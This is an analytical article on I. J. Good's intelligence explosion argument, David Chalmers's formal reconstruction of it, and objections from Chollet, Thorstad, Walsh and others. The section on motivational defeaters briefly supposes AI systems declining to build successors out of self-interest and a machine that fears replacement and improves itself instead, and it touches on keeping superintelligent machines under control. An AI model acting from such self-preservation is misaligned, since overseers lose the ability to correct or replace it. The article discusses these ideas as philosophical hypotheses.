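# I. J. Good's intelligence explosion argument: formal versions and objections

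## Good's argument and Chalmers's reconstruction of it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence to levels far above the human, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued for it in three sentences in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. A machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument with numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. (Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, whether or not anything goes to infinity.) Critics have mostly disputed the assumptions that intelligence is a single capacity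 which a machine can raise by itself and that a more intelligent machine is a correspondingly better designer.

### Good's 1965 passage

Good (1916–2009) helped found modern Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in. According to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009), he broke German codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* in 1967. MacTutor's online biography, *Irving John Good*, quotes an interview in which Good recalled that he and Turing also talked about machine intelligence at Bletchley.

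The idea is older than the 1965 paper. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, guessed that a machine would overtake people intellectually at about the point where it could program itself. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, imagined a machine costing $100 million that starts designing a better one, at which point an "explosion" would "clearly occur". He expected the change to be quick, because a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it approached a "critical size". He therefore favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which would slow the transition and give people time to adapt.

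Good's 1965 passage defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". From this Good directly concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He adds that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers and MacTutor both end their quotation just before that proviso. The omission doesn't affect the argument for an explosion, since the proviso concerns how people would benefit from one.

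Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument is conditional and doesn't specify one. He also answered the objection that a machine only as intelligent as a person wouldn't be worth building because producing a person costs much less. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, though he gave no argument for that figure.

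Good's phrase "even better machines" could mean machines better than any human could design, or machines better than the ultraintelligent machine itself. By definition, that machine designs better than humans do, so it can design a machine better than any human could. This alone doesn't show that it can design one better than itself. Chalmers supplies the missing step by noting that humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is no better than the best machine humans can design. If it can design a machine better than that, it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, as long as greater intelligence again means greater skill at design.

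Even so, better successors do not guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the second achieves a gain of 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than its maker, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. Good's three sentences do not rule this out. A parody in *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers 2012) shows the same problem. Chalmers built it from a remark by a teacher in a Berkeley audience. In the parody, a superteacher surpasses all existing teachers and, because teaching teachers is part of teaching, could produce still better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Few people will believe that, and one likely reason is that the pupils of a teacher who is 10 per cent better do not themselves become 10 per cent better at teaching.

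### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers defines three grades of machine. *AI* is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. These definitions make sense only if the intelligence of very different systems can be compared, and many researchers doubt that it can. Chalmers also stipulates that intelligence is measured by behaviour alone, to avoid the question of whether the machine understands anything or is conscious.

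The argument then has three premises:

1. *Equivalence:* people will build AI before long.
2. *Extension:* once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. *Amplification:* once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters", which means roughly that nothing stops the designers from using the abilities they have. Together the premises imply that there will be AI++ "before too long".

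Chalmers deliberately sets loose time limits, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. He put the odds of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat better than even, and said in 2010 that he would be surprised if it arrived within three decades. The limits still help answer an objection from the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that the conclusion is too weak to matter because human intelligence is growing anyway, with IQ scores rising by about three points a decade and culture developing too. Chalmers replied that three points a decade adds up to 90 points in 300 years, which might be enough to reach AI+ but would fall far short of AI++.

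Chalmers offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first relies on brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce roughly how the brain behaves. If the brain is a machine, and if people will be able to emulate it within centuries, then they will be able to build AI. The second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The evolutionary argument is weaker because, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out, intelligence might be an extraordinarily rare accident. Any beings who ask how easily evolution produces intelligence will find that it did so in their own case, however unlikely that was. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers found such worries serious enough to rely mostly on the emulation argument.

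The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, because improving how people reproduce need not make their children more intelligent, though genetic engineering may one day change this. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible, because engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm and run it for longer. If emulation comes first, Chalmers expects it to speed the search for one of these other methods, for instance by letting researchers run emulated brains on faster hardware or experiment on them. The premise requires only a small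 improvement on human-level AI, and the method need not go on improving after that.

### The amplification argument

The amplification premise is Good's own claim, and Chalmers adds more to it than to any other part of the argument. He calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀, which in the simplest case is a group of human engineers. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by a margin δ (delta), and one system is *significantly* more intelligent than another if the margin between them is at least δ. AI₂ is defined as a system that AI₁ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI₁. AI₃ is defined the same way relative to AI₂, and so on.

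The proof is by induction, which establishes a claim for every whole number by proving it for the first and showing that each case implies the next. If AI+ exists, AI₁ exists by definition. If AIₙ exists, then absent defeaters AIₙ₊₁ will exist. So the sequence continues without end, and since every step is at least δ, some machine in it is an AI++.

The argument depends on the step from AIₙ to AIₙ₊₁. By definition, AIₙ₋₁ created AIₙ, AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁, and absent defeaters, systems use their capacities to create. The substantive claim is that if AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁, it can create a system significantly more intelligent than *any* that AIₙ₋₁ can create. Since AIₙ is one of the systems AIₙ₋₁ can create, AIₙ can create a system that exceeds AIₙ by at least δ.

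Chalmers calls the underlying assumption a *proportionality thesis*: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His formal version makes δ a ratio. In a slightly simplified notation, write g(x) for the intelligence of a system x and d(x) for the intelligence of the best system that x can create. The thesis is that whenever a is more intelligent than b,

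d(a) / d(b) ≥ g(a) / g(b).

Let g(AI₁) = δ × g(AI₀), with δ greater than 1. AI₀ created AI₁, so d(AI₀) is at least g(AI₁). By the thesis, d(AI₁) is at least δ × d(AI₀), and therefore at least δ × g(AI₁). So AI₁ can create a machine δ times as intelligent as itself. The same calculation applies to AI₂ and every later machine, so after n generations intelligence is at least δⁿ times its starting value.

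If δ = 1.1, each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before. Intelligence is then about 2.6 times its starting level after 10 generations, 11 times after 25 and 97 times after 48. If a hundredfold rise is enough for AI++, the 49th generation reaches it. With steps of 1 per cent, the same rise would take 463 generations, which is still a finite number.

Chalmers's argument needs the thesis to hold only within one class of systems, for one value of δ, over a finite number of generations, perhaps a hundred. A physical ceiling on intelligence therefore matters only if it lies below AI++. Chalmers concedes that the choice of scale matters, since a thesis that is true on one scale of intelligence can fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

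The fixed δ also rules out the shrinking series of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent, but only formally. The AI researcher Drew McDermott called the argument unsound because ever smaller increases converge on a limit. Chalmers answered that the definitions allow no step smaller than δ. His reply is logically correct, but it moves the whole disagreement to the proportionality thesis, where somebody still has to show that the steps will not shrink. Chalmers accepts this, saying that he has no knockdown argument and that the prospects for a full-blown explosion may depend largely on the thesis.

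### The speed explosion

The induction establishes how far intelligence rises, but not how long the rise takes. That depends on the generation time, which is the time from one system to its improved successor. Forty-nine generations of two years each would take 98 years. To fit them into 30 years, and so satisfy "within decades", each generation would have to take about seven months. Chalmers gets the speed by adding the premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

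The *speed explosion* is a stronger claim. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers, and that machines of human ability take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, converges to 4, so in theory speed becomes infinite four years after the machines take over.

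None of these machines has to be more intelligent than the first, so the two explosions are logically separate. Machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or get more intelligent while each generation still took two years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of the idea, relied on this distinction in a 1996 mailing-list exchange with Hanson. Hanson had suggested that increasing intelligence might get harder so fast that more intelligent beings would take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky replied that ever-faster hardware would more than make up for any such difficulty, even with no gain in intelligence.

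If each generation is both twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, infinitely many generations fit into the four years. Chalmers grants that physics forbids this, and suggests only that speed and intelligence might both far exceed the human level before reaching a physical limit. The idealisation is larger than it may appear, since by the 49th generation, when intelligence has risen a hundredfold, the machines would run about 560 trillion times as fast as the first designers.

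Chalmers credits the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, whose own model concerns money and numbers of researchers. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

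dc/dt = R × x and d(ln x)/dt = A × c.

In words, the community grows as fast as spending buys new members, and computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff set the constant A so that a community of fixed size would double x every four years. The two equations combine into

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R,

and because c appears squared, growth outruns any exponential and reaches infinity at a finite date. If a year's spending would buy a tenth of the original community at the starting price, that date is about 11 years away. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He warned that such results usually mean that the equations stop being valid near the critical point, and the part he distrusted was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate. He still thought a hundredfold growth of the community within those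 11 years very likely.

### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers divides the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. A capacity is self-amplifying if its growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems that have it. There is a structural obstacle if no such capacity exists, and diminishing returns fall into this category. There is a correlation obstacle if machines amplify some capacity, such as programming skill, but the abilities people care about, such as doing science, don't rise with it. There is a manifestation obstacle if the capacity exists but something, called a defeater, keeps it from being used.

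On Chalmers's definition, a defeater can only stop intelligent systems from exercising a capacity they already have. If a defeater were anything that prevents an explosion, the conclusion would be that there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it, which nobody could dispute. If the tenth machine in the line is unable to design a significantly better eleventh, the amplification premise is false, and the inability does not count as a defeater. A government ban on designing the eleventh machine does count as one, because it leaves the premise standing. Chalmers admits that the distinction is blurred in places, since a shortage of resources can look like either an unfavourable circumstance or a lack of capacity.

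Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, mainly disasters and shortages. Chalmers cannot rule out that a war or technological accident will halt progress before AI+ arrives. He notes that most feedback loops in nature eventually run out of some resource, but he expects the foreseeable energy supply to last for many generations of AI+, which would probably also find new sources.

Motivational defeaters are a lack of desire to build the next system, or a desire to prevent it. People might decide against building AI, or outlaw it. AI+ systems might not want successors, either because they were designed that way or because they conclude that successors would be against their interests. Good knew a version of this from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He replied that the machine could instead add equipment to itself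 until it had improved "out of all recognition". His reply addresses a machine's fear of being replaced, but not the possibility that a machine has no wish to improve or that people forbid the work.

Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely, partly by elimination: he sees at least a reasonable initial case that the structural and correlation obstacles can be overcome, and he doubts that energy will run short. He considers an optimist's reply that a single AI+ that greatly values creating its successors would be enough to carry the process through. He thinks this may well be right if that system comes first, but if it comes later, other AI+ systems may be able to control it. His evidence on whether people would hold back is anecdotal. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy told him that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because that would only raise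 the chance of a foreign power getting there first.

### How the commentators divided

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two issues to Chalmers's article in 2012. In *Introduction*, the guest editor, Uziel Awret (2012), says he gathered invited and submitted commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, scientists and writers. Chalmers counted 26 articles in his reply. By his count, about four wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that an explosion is likely (those by Marcus Hutter, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Frank Tipler), and about eleven more leaned that way or discussed the possibility sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical, including those by Hanson and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and about seven were sceptical outright. Chalmers did not classify the remaining article, by the philosopher Richard Brown, because it was about consciousness.

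These responses make a poor poll because the contributors were interested enough in the subject to write about it, and some supporters had reasons unrelated to Good's. Tipler, a physicist, derived the explosion from a theory about the collapse of the universe, while Schmidhuber expected it because he was confident in his own design for self-improving programs. Of the seven outright sceptics, only McDermott, Selmer Bringsjord and Arkady Plotnitsky engaged with the premises in detail.

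The proportionality thesis got the least attention, and Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on it. Awret does credit one commentator, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, with suggesting that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design. But in his reply Chalmers addressed a different point of Aleksander's, that designing something more intelligent than a human would require complete self-knowledge. He answered that machine learning and artificial evolution might reach greater-than-human intelligence by routes quite unlike the human one.

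## Whether intelligence is a single capacity that a machine can raise by itself

### The scale problem

Chalmers's calculation ends with a machine about a hundred times as intelligent as the first, but it isn't obvious what that means. If the first machine scores 100 and each successor scores 10 per cent more than its maker, the score after 49 generations is about 10,700. If each score is replaced by its base-10 logarithm, the same machines go from 2.00 to 4.03, gaining about 0.04 at each step. Both scales rank the machines in the same order, but growth is exponential on the first and linear on the second.

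Chalmers concedes that the choice of scale matters, and he allows only measures that fit ordinary judgements closely enough for a hundredfold rise to count as superintelligence. Somebody must therefore still judge by intuition that the 49th machine is to the cleverest human as that human is to a mouse. Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. That is a fair answer on whether a rise would matter, but it doesn't help to determine how large the rise is.

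The same problem affects graphs of present-day AI. The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that combines scores on many tests, and the index rises in a nearly straight line. The evaluator METR publishes time horizons, which curve steeply upwards. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the two graphs show essentially the same trend on different scales, and that neither scale has units of capability. The time horizon was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes were units of capability, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined.

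### The argument without the word "intelligence"

Intelligence may also not be a single measurable quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a general factor called *g*. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, whom Chalmers cites, argues that *g* is a statistical artefact. The *ADELE technical blog* lists three analyses of language models, which found one, two and three underlying factors, and attributes the disagreement partly to changes in which systems the researchers tested. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect machines to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, in patterns unlike those seen in people.

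Chalmers foresaw this objection and restated the argument for specific capacities. Let G be some skill, such as programming. G is self-amplifying if people can create systems with more of it than they have and the proportionality thesis holds for it. Let H be a capacity people care about, such as some kind of reasoning. If G is self-amplifying and H rises with it, then absent defeaters, both will rise far above human levels.

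The two links in this argument differ in strength. One measure *strictly tracks* another if multiplying the first by some factor always multiplies the second by at least as much. The proportionality thesis requires G to strictly track the ability to create G. G only has to track H *loosely*, meaning that for any level of H, some level of G guarantees it. If each generation raises G by 10 per cent and the desired level of H requires a thousandfold rise in G, reaching it takes 73 generations, compared with 49 for a hundredfold rise.

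Loose tracking is a weak condition. It would hold if H were the logarithm of G, but H would then rise by the same small amount in every generation while G exploded. The premises therefore guarantee that H reaches the level in question, but not that it explodes in any ordinary sense.

If H doesn't even loosely track G, there is a correlation obstacle, and G can explode without H rising. Forecasting is a plausible case. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because they think most of the remaining error comes from chance. If they are right, programming skill could rise a thousandfold and election forecasts would barely improve.

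Chalmers calls the extent of the correlations an open question, but he suspects there will be enough. His argument requires them to hold within only one type of system. G also doesn't have to correlate with H itself, as long as it correlates with the ability to create systems that have H. For example, a better designer may be able to create happier systems even if it isn't happier itself.

The restatement makes the scale problem more manageable, because some skills have natural units. If a machine does a fixed programming job in half the time, the ratio is the same whether time is measured in seconds or hours. The problem remains, though, because strict tracking compares ratios, and taking logarithms changes them.

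### Chollet and the "no free lunch" theorem

The AI researcher François Chollet disputed the basis of the idea in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He allows that civilisation may eventually produce machines more intelligent than any one person, but denies that such a machine could then set off an explosion by redesigning itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

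Chollet first claims that general intelligence does not exist. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems. A method can therefore be good only at particular kinds of problem. Octopuses and humans, for example, are each good at the problems of their own way of life.

Coin flips show both why the theorem is true and why Yudkowsky thinks it is irrelevant. Suppose that all eight possible sequences of three flips are equally likely. Two of them begin with two heads, and of those, one ends in heads and the other in tails. The same is true after any other opening, so no method of prediction does better than guessing. But someone who believed that all sequences were equally likely would still put the chance of another head at 50 per cent after seeing a thousand in a row.

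In an orderly world, some methods learn and others don't. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for predicting flips of a coin of unknown bias, puts the chance of heads after M heads and N tails at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads on the next flip. If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the rule gets close to that figure within a couple of hundred flips. It is more general than a method that always answers "73 per cent", which does slightly better on this coin and badly on most others. A person is more general still. Shown heads, tails, tails over and over, a person spots the pattern, while Laplace's rule only settles on a one-third chance of heads. Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction as the most general method. It was devised by Ray Solomonoff, who also modelled the speed explosion, and it considers every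 pattern that a program could generate and favours the simpler ones.

So "more general" means doing well across a wider range of the orderly environments that the real world contains. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was blunter in his December 2017 blog post *Quickies*, calling the theorem trivial and Chollet's use of it "not a promising sign". The objection defeats the argument from the theorem, but it doesn't establish how far a machine could surpass people, since no computer can run Solomonoff induction.

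Chollet's position doesn't depend on the theorem, however. In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he granted that all intelligent systems have some generality, but held that each remains specialised in one category of problems. He pointed out that people have little working memory and are bad at planning years ahead. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, likewise question whether humans are truly general, and argue for specialised AI. Even if they and Chollet are right, Chalmers's version survives, because a machine that specialised in designing AI systems would have the G it requires. Specialisation would instead cast doubt on the link from G to other abilities.

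### Body, upbringing and environment

Chollet next argues that a mind works only together with a body and surroundings suited to it. He imagines a human brain in the body of an octopus and doubts that it would survive more than a few days. He adds that feral children don't develop human intelligence and can't acquire language later. If he is right, improving the brain alone wouldn't raise intelligence, just as speeding up the conveyor belt alone wouldn't raise a factory's output.

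Yudkowsky grants that the part of the brain that controls movement may be unable to learn an octopus's body, but says people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, just as they learn to fly aeroplanes, which evolution never prepared them to do. On feral children, he points out that evolution had no reason to make the brain able to develop without company, because children nearly always had it. The visual part of the brain needs light in childhood for the same reason. These facts show what the human brain relies on, but not how much of its ability comes from outside or whether an engineer could supply the missing part another way.

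In 2012, Chalmers had already answered commentators who raised embodiment and culture. If intelligence needs them, he wrote, "AI can simply build them in", either by giving the machine a robot body and other intelligent systems for company, or by simulating the surroundings along with the brain. He allowed perhaps an extra century for this. That delay is acceptable for a claim that AI will arrive within centuries, but it would matter a great deal if every generation of machines needed its own long upbringing.

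The disagreement is therefore about how much experience a new mind needs and how quickly it can gain that experience. Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. It learned Go by playing against itself for three days and surpassed all human players without studying any human games. This shows that a machine doesn't always need the culture that people need. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly and very fast, and nobody can simulate a clinical trial or a war that way.

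### Whether the brain is the bottleneck

Chollet also argues that people's surroundings, not their brains, already limit what they achieve. If brains were the limit, he argues, people with extraordinary IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he said that Einstein achieved what he did because a genius met a big problem at the right time. Had he not met that problem, he might have remained a patent clerk, and many people of equal ability probably remain in similar obscurity.

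Aaronson answered the point about high IQs by citing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Yudkowsky argues that the differences between people are too small to settle the matter in any case, since Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. Chimpanzees also differ in ability, but nobody could have inferred from the limits of the cleverest one that no primate would ever reach the Moon.

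Chollet also wrote that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, progress might speed up by a factor of 50. He offers no evidence for the figure, but any factor well above 1 contradicts Chollet's claim. Yudkowsky also concedes a good deal to Chollet, because under his guess the unimproved parts of the process cancel 95 per cent of the gain.

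### Civilisation as the system that improves itself

Chollet argues that most human intelligence is outside the skull, in books, computers, institutions and other people. He expects civilisation as a whole to build the first superhuman AI, over a long time. He thinks no single AI will be able to build a better one alone, just as no single person can. In his view, civilisation has been improving itself for millennia, and a better brain will be one more tool in that process.

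This objection reveals a gap in Good's argument. The amplification argument requires the machine to be a better designer than its creator. Good's machine and Chalmers's AI+ both surpass any individual, but the creator of such a machine is an organisation of many people with their tools. A machine can be cleverer than each of those people and still be a worse designer than all of them together.

Yudkowsky replies that Chollet's argument depends on the general rule that no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilisation has got by working hard at it. Chess and Go programs break that rule. Yudkowsky also cites a game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. The game suggests that people combine their efforts very inefficiently. Still, none of these examples involves designing AI, and organisations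 built the chess and Go programs.

Once one machine can do the work of an AI researcher, its owners can run as many copies as their hardware allows. Together, the copies might outdo an organisation that a single machine couldn't. Noahpinion makes the general point that people can produce more machine intelligence by building data centres, whereas the supply of human intelligence depends on birth rates. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, after reading Chollet's essay, agreed that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence. But he thought that simulating a larger and faster population of merely average people would speed up scientific discovery.

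### Whether self-improving systems progress in a straight line

Chollet accepts that systems can improve themselves, and in 2019 he called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing". But he argues that it doesn't lead to an explosion, because whenever one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. His chief example is science, which improves its own tools by producing better instruments and computers. According to Chollet, science consumes exponentially growing resources but progresses at a constant rate.

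Chollet's evidence in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview is a study by the physicist Michael Nielsen. As Chollet describes it, experts rated the significance of major discoveries over the past 100 to 150 years, and the total significance per year stayed roughly flat in every discipline. The numbers of papers and patents rise exponentially, but Chollet thinks these measure how many people work in science. He explains the flat output by saying that easy discoveries run out, newcomers have more to learn and communication gets harder as a field grows. In a clip of the same interview, the AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he says that the comparison with science is "not like a mathematical proof of anything".

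Chollet's essay goes further and states that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor in each period. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has grown this way. He broadly accepts that recent science has progressed at a steady rate, but blames human institutions for this. He adds that each new scientist has to learn everything from scratch, while a machine's knowledge can be copied. Barak disagrees with Chollet that progress has been steady, and argues that science has been accelerating because it supplies its own tools. For instance, quantum physics led to better computers, and computer simulations now help physicists.

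This disagreement again comes partly from the choice of scale. Economists measure output in money, which can grow exponentially, while Nielsen's experts judged the significance of discoveries. If an expert rates a discovery by how much it added relative to what people knew at the time, the ratings will stay flat when knowledge grows by a constant percentage each year. Neither measure shows how fast an AI system would improve.

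Aaronson found "some valuable critiques" in Chollet's essay but nothing close to a proof that an intelligence explosion is impossible. That seems right, because the bottleneck argument only gives a reason to expect a slower process than Good's. How much slower depends on quantities that Chollet did not estimate.

### Chollet's tests and his later views

In 2017 Chollet described existing AI systems as extremely narrow, each confined to a task such as playing Go or sorting images. Two years later he proposed a test of broader ability. According to *ARC-AGI*, a page by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills on unfamiliar tasks. The original test consists of small visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples.

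In 2025, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 0 per cent on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, and that OpenAI's o3 scored 1 to 2 per cent. Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026) describes the third version as a test of whether a system can learn and adapt in entirely new environments.

Still, Chollet's 2017 description of AI as narrow no longer fits. Smith, writing on Noahpinion in 2026, reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem open for 87 years, and that AI is improving rapidly in every cognitive ability. He quotes Clifford Sosin, who describes a tool that writes excellent code and beats people at a surprisingly wide range of tasks. AI's strengths are uneven, but Smith finds that the remaining human advantages tend to vanish soon after people identify them. Low scores from 2025 are therefore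 a poor guide to what later models can do.

ARC scores, high or low, provide very little evidence about self-improvement. No ARC task involves designing a better AI system, and the tests don't separate AI's contribution to the newer models from that of engineers and additional computing power. In a 2025 post that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Chollet also called the first version of ARC the most basic test of adaptability possible, one that a system would fail only if it had almost no ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

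In posts from March 2026 that Noahpinion reproduces, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where further improvement eventually becomes marginal. He thinks individual humans are not quite at the bound. Machines will also have greater speed and perfect memory, but he argues people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

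If he is right, the scale problem has an answer that rules out Chalmers's conclusion. If, for illustration, people convert experience into skill at 80 per cent of the best possible rate, no machine can be more than 1.25 times as intelligent as a person, and the hundredfold rise is impossible. Chalmers considered such a ceiling in 2010 and thought it would be surprising if evolution had come close to it so recently. Chollet's posts don't include a measurement that would place people near the bound. A small gain in roundness can also have more than a marginal effect. Smith mentions, for a different purpose, the mirrors that Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines, which are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre.

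In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Alex Towell uses the "no free lunch" theorem against Chollet. An optimum exists only relative to some set of problems, so people may be close to optimal at the problems their ancestors faced and far from it at others. The theorem alone proves no more here than it did when Chollet used it in 2017, but Towell also gives an example. A protein's shape depends on thousands of interacting parts, and people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. A notebook stores more items but doesn't help anyone think about them together. DeepMind's AlphaFold program can nevertheless predict the shapes. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is itself an external tool that people built and use.

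Smith thinks Chollet may be right about the ceiling, but expects machines to transform the economy anyway through their numbers, speed and ability to find patterns too complicated for people to grasp. Under Chalmers's definitions that would not be an intelligence explosion, because he does not count speed as intelligence. But he expected a limited rise in intelligence, combined with a large rise in speed, to produce at least some of the same effects.

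## Whether a more intelligent machine is a proportionately better designer

Even if intelligence is one measurable capacity and people are far below its upper limit, an explosion requires each machine to use its extra intelligence to design a proportionately better successor. Chalmers thinks this proportionality thesis is perhaps the most promising point for opponents to attack. It could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because each gain leads to a smaller one, or because more intelligent systems are not better designers.

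### Chalmers's defence

Chalmers takes diminishing returns seriously but suspects that returns would grow. He argues that systems 10 per cent better at intellectual work would make all sorts of breakthroughs, so the next generation might gain much more than 10 per cent. As evidence, he cites Alan Turing, whose work led to the computer. The average person designs nothing of importance, though Chalmers considers the gap in design ability between the two relatively small.

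The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) rejects this evidence in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He points out that it is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then, because the thesis has to hold over many generations. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't link intelligence to design. If design ability is the quantity that grows, Turing's machines needed to have some, and it isn't obvious that they had any. Turing's success is also a reason to think that the gap in design ability was large. The thesis may still be true, but given these objections, the Turing example doesn't support it.

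Chalmers also considers whether step-by-step improvement might get stuck. If all possible designs form a landscape in which height represents intelligence, a designer who takes only small upward steps will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a higher one elsewhere. Chalmers replies that this landscape has so many dimensions that there are many ways up, and that a designer can also spot a promising region and leap to it. Aircraft engineers leapt this way when they moved from propellers to jets. Such "hill-leaping" could get a designer out of a dead end, but it doesn't determine how much more intelligent the next design would be.

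Chalmers answered Drew McDermott's point about ever smaller increases by appealing to his own definitions. McDermott also objected that no method of improvement can be extended forever. Chalmers replied that he needs an extendible method only for the small step from AI to AI+. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods. He still thinks it very unlikely that evolution has come close to the limit of intelligence, but even if it had, he argues, speed and numbers might produce something close to superintelligence. He suggests that a being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists achieved in five years would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs.

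Chalmers allows that the brain's limited capacity may cause diminishing returns in the "superteacher" parody. A designer of AI can give its successor more memory and a different architecture, which no teacher can do for a pupil. That removes one cause of diminishing returns, though there may be others.

### What Walsh denies

The AI researcher Toby Walsh gives six arguments against a "singularity" in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He uses the word to mean that a machine redesigns itself and its intelligence then grows exponentially, quickly exceeding the human level by orders of magnitude. Walsh still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but thought that people might have to program much of it themselves.

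Exponential runaway is a stronger claim than Chalmers's conclusion, which requires only that superintelligence follow AI+ within decades. Suppose the first machine scores 100 and each generation adds 10 points, rather than 10 per cent. The score then grows linearly and reaches 10,000 after 990 generations. At ten days per generation, that would take about 27 years. Walsh's objection to exponential growth could therefore be correct without refuting Chalmers's conclusion.

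### How fast the gains shrink

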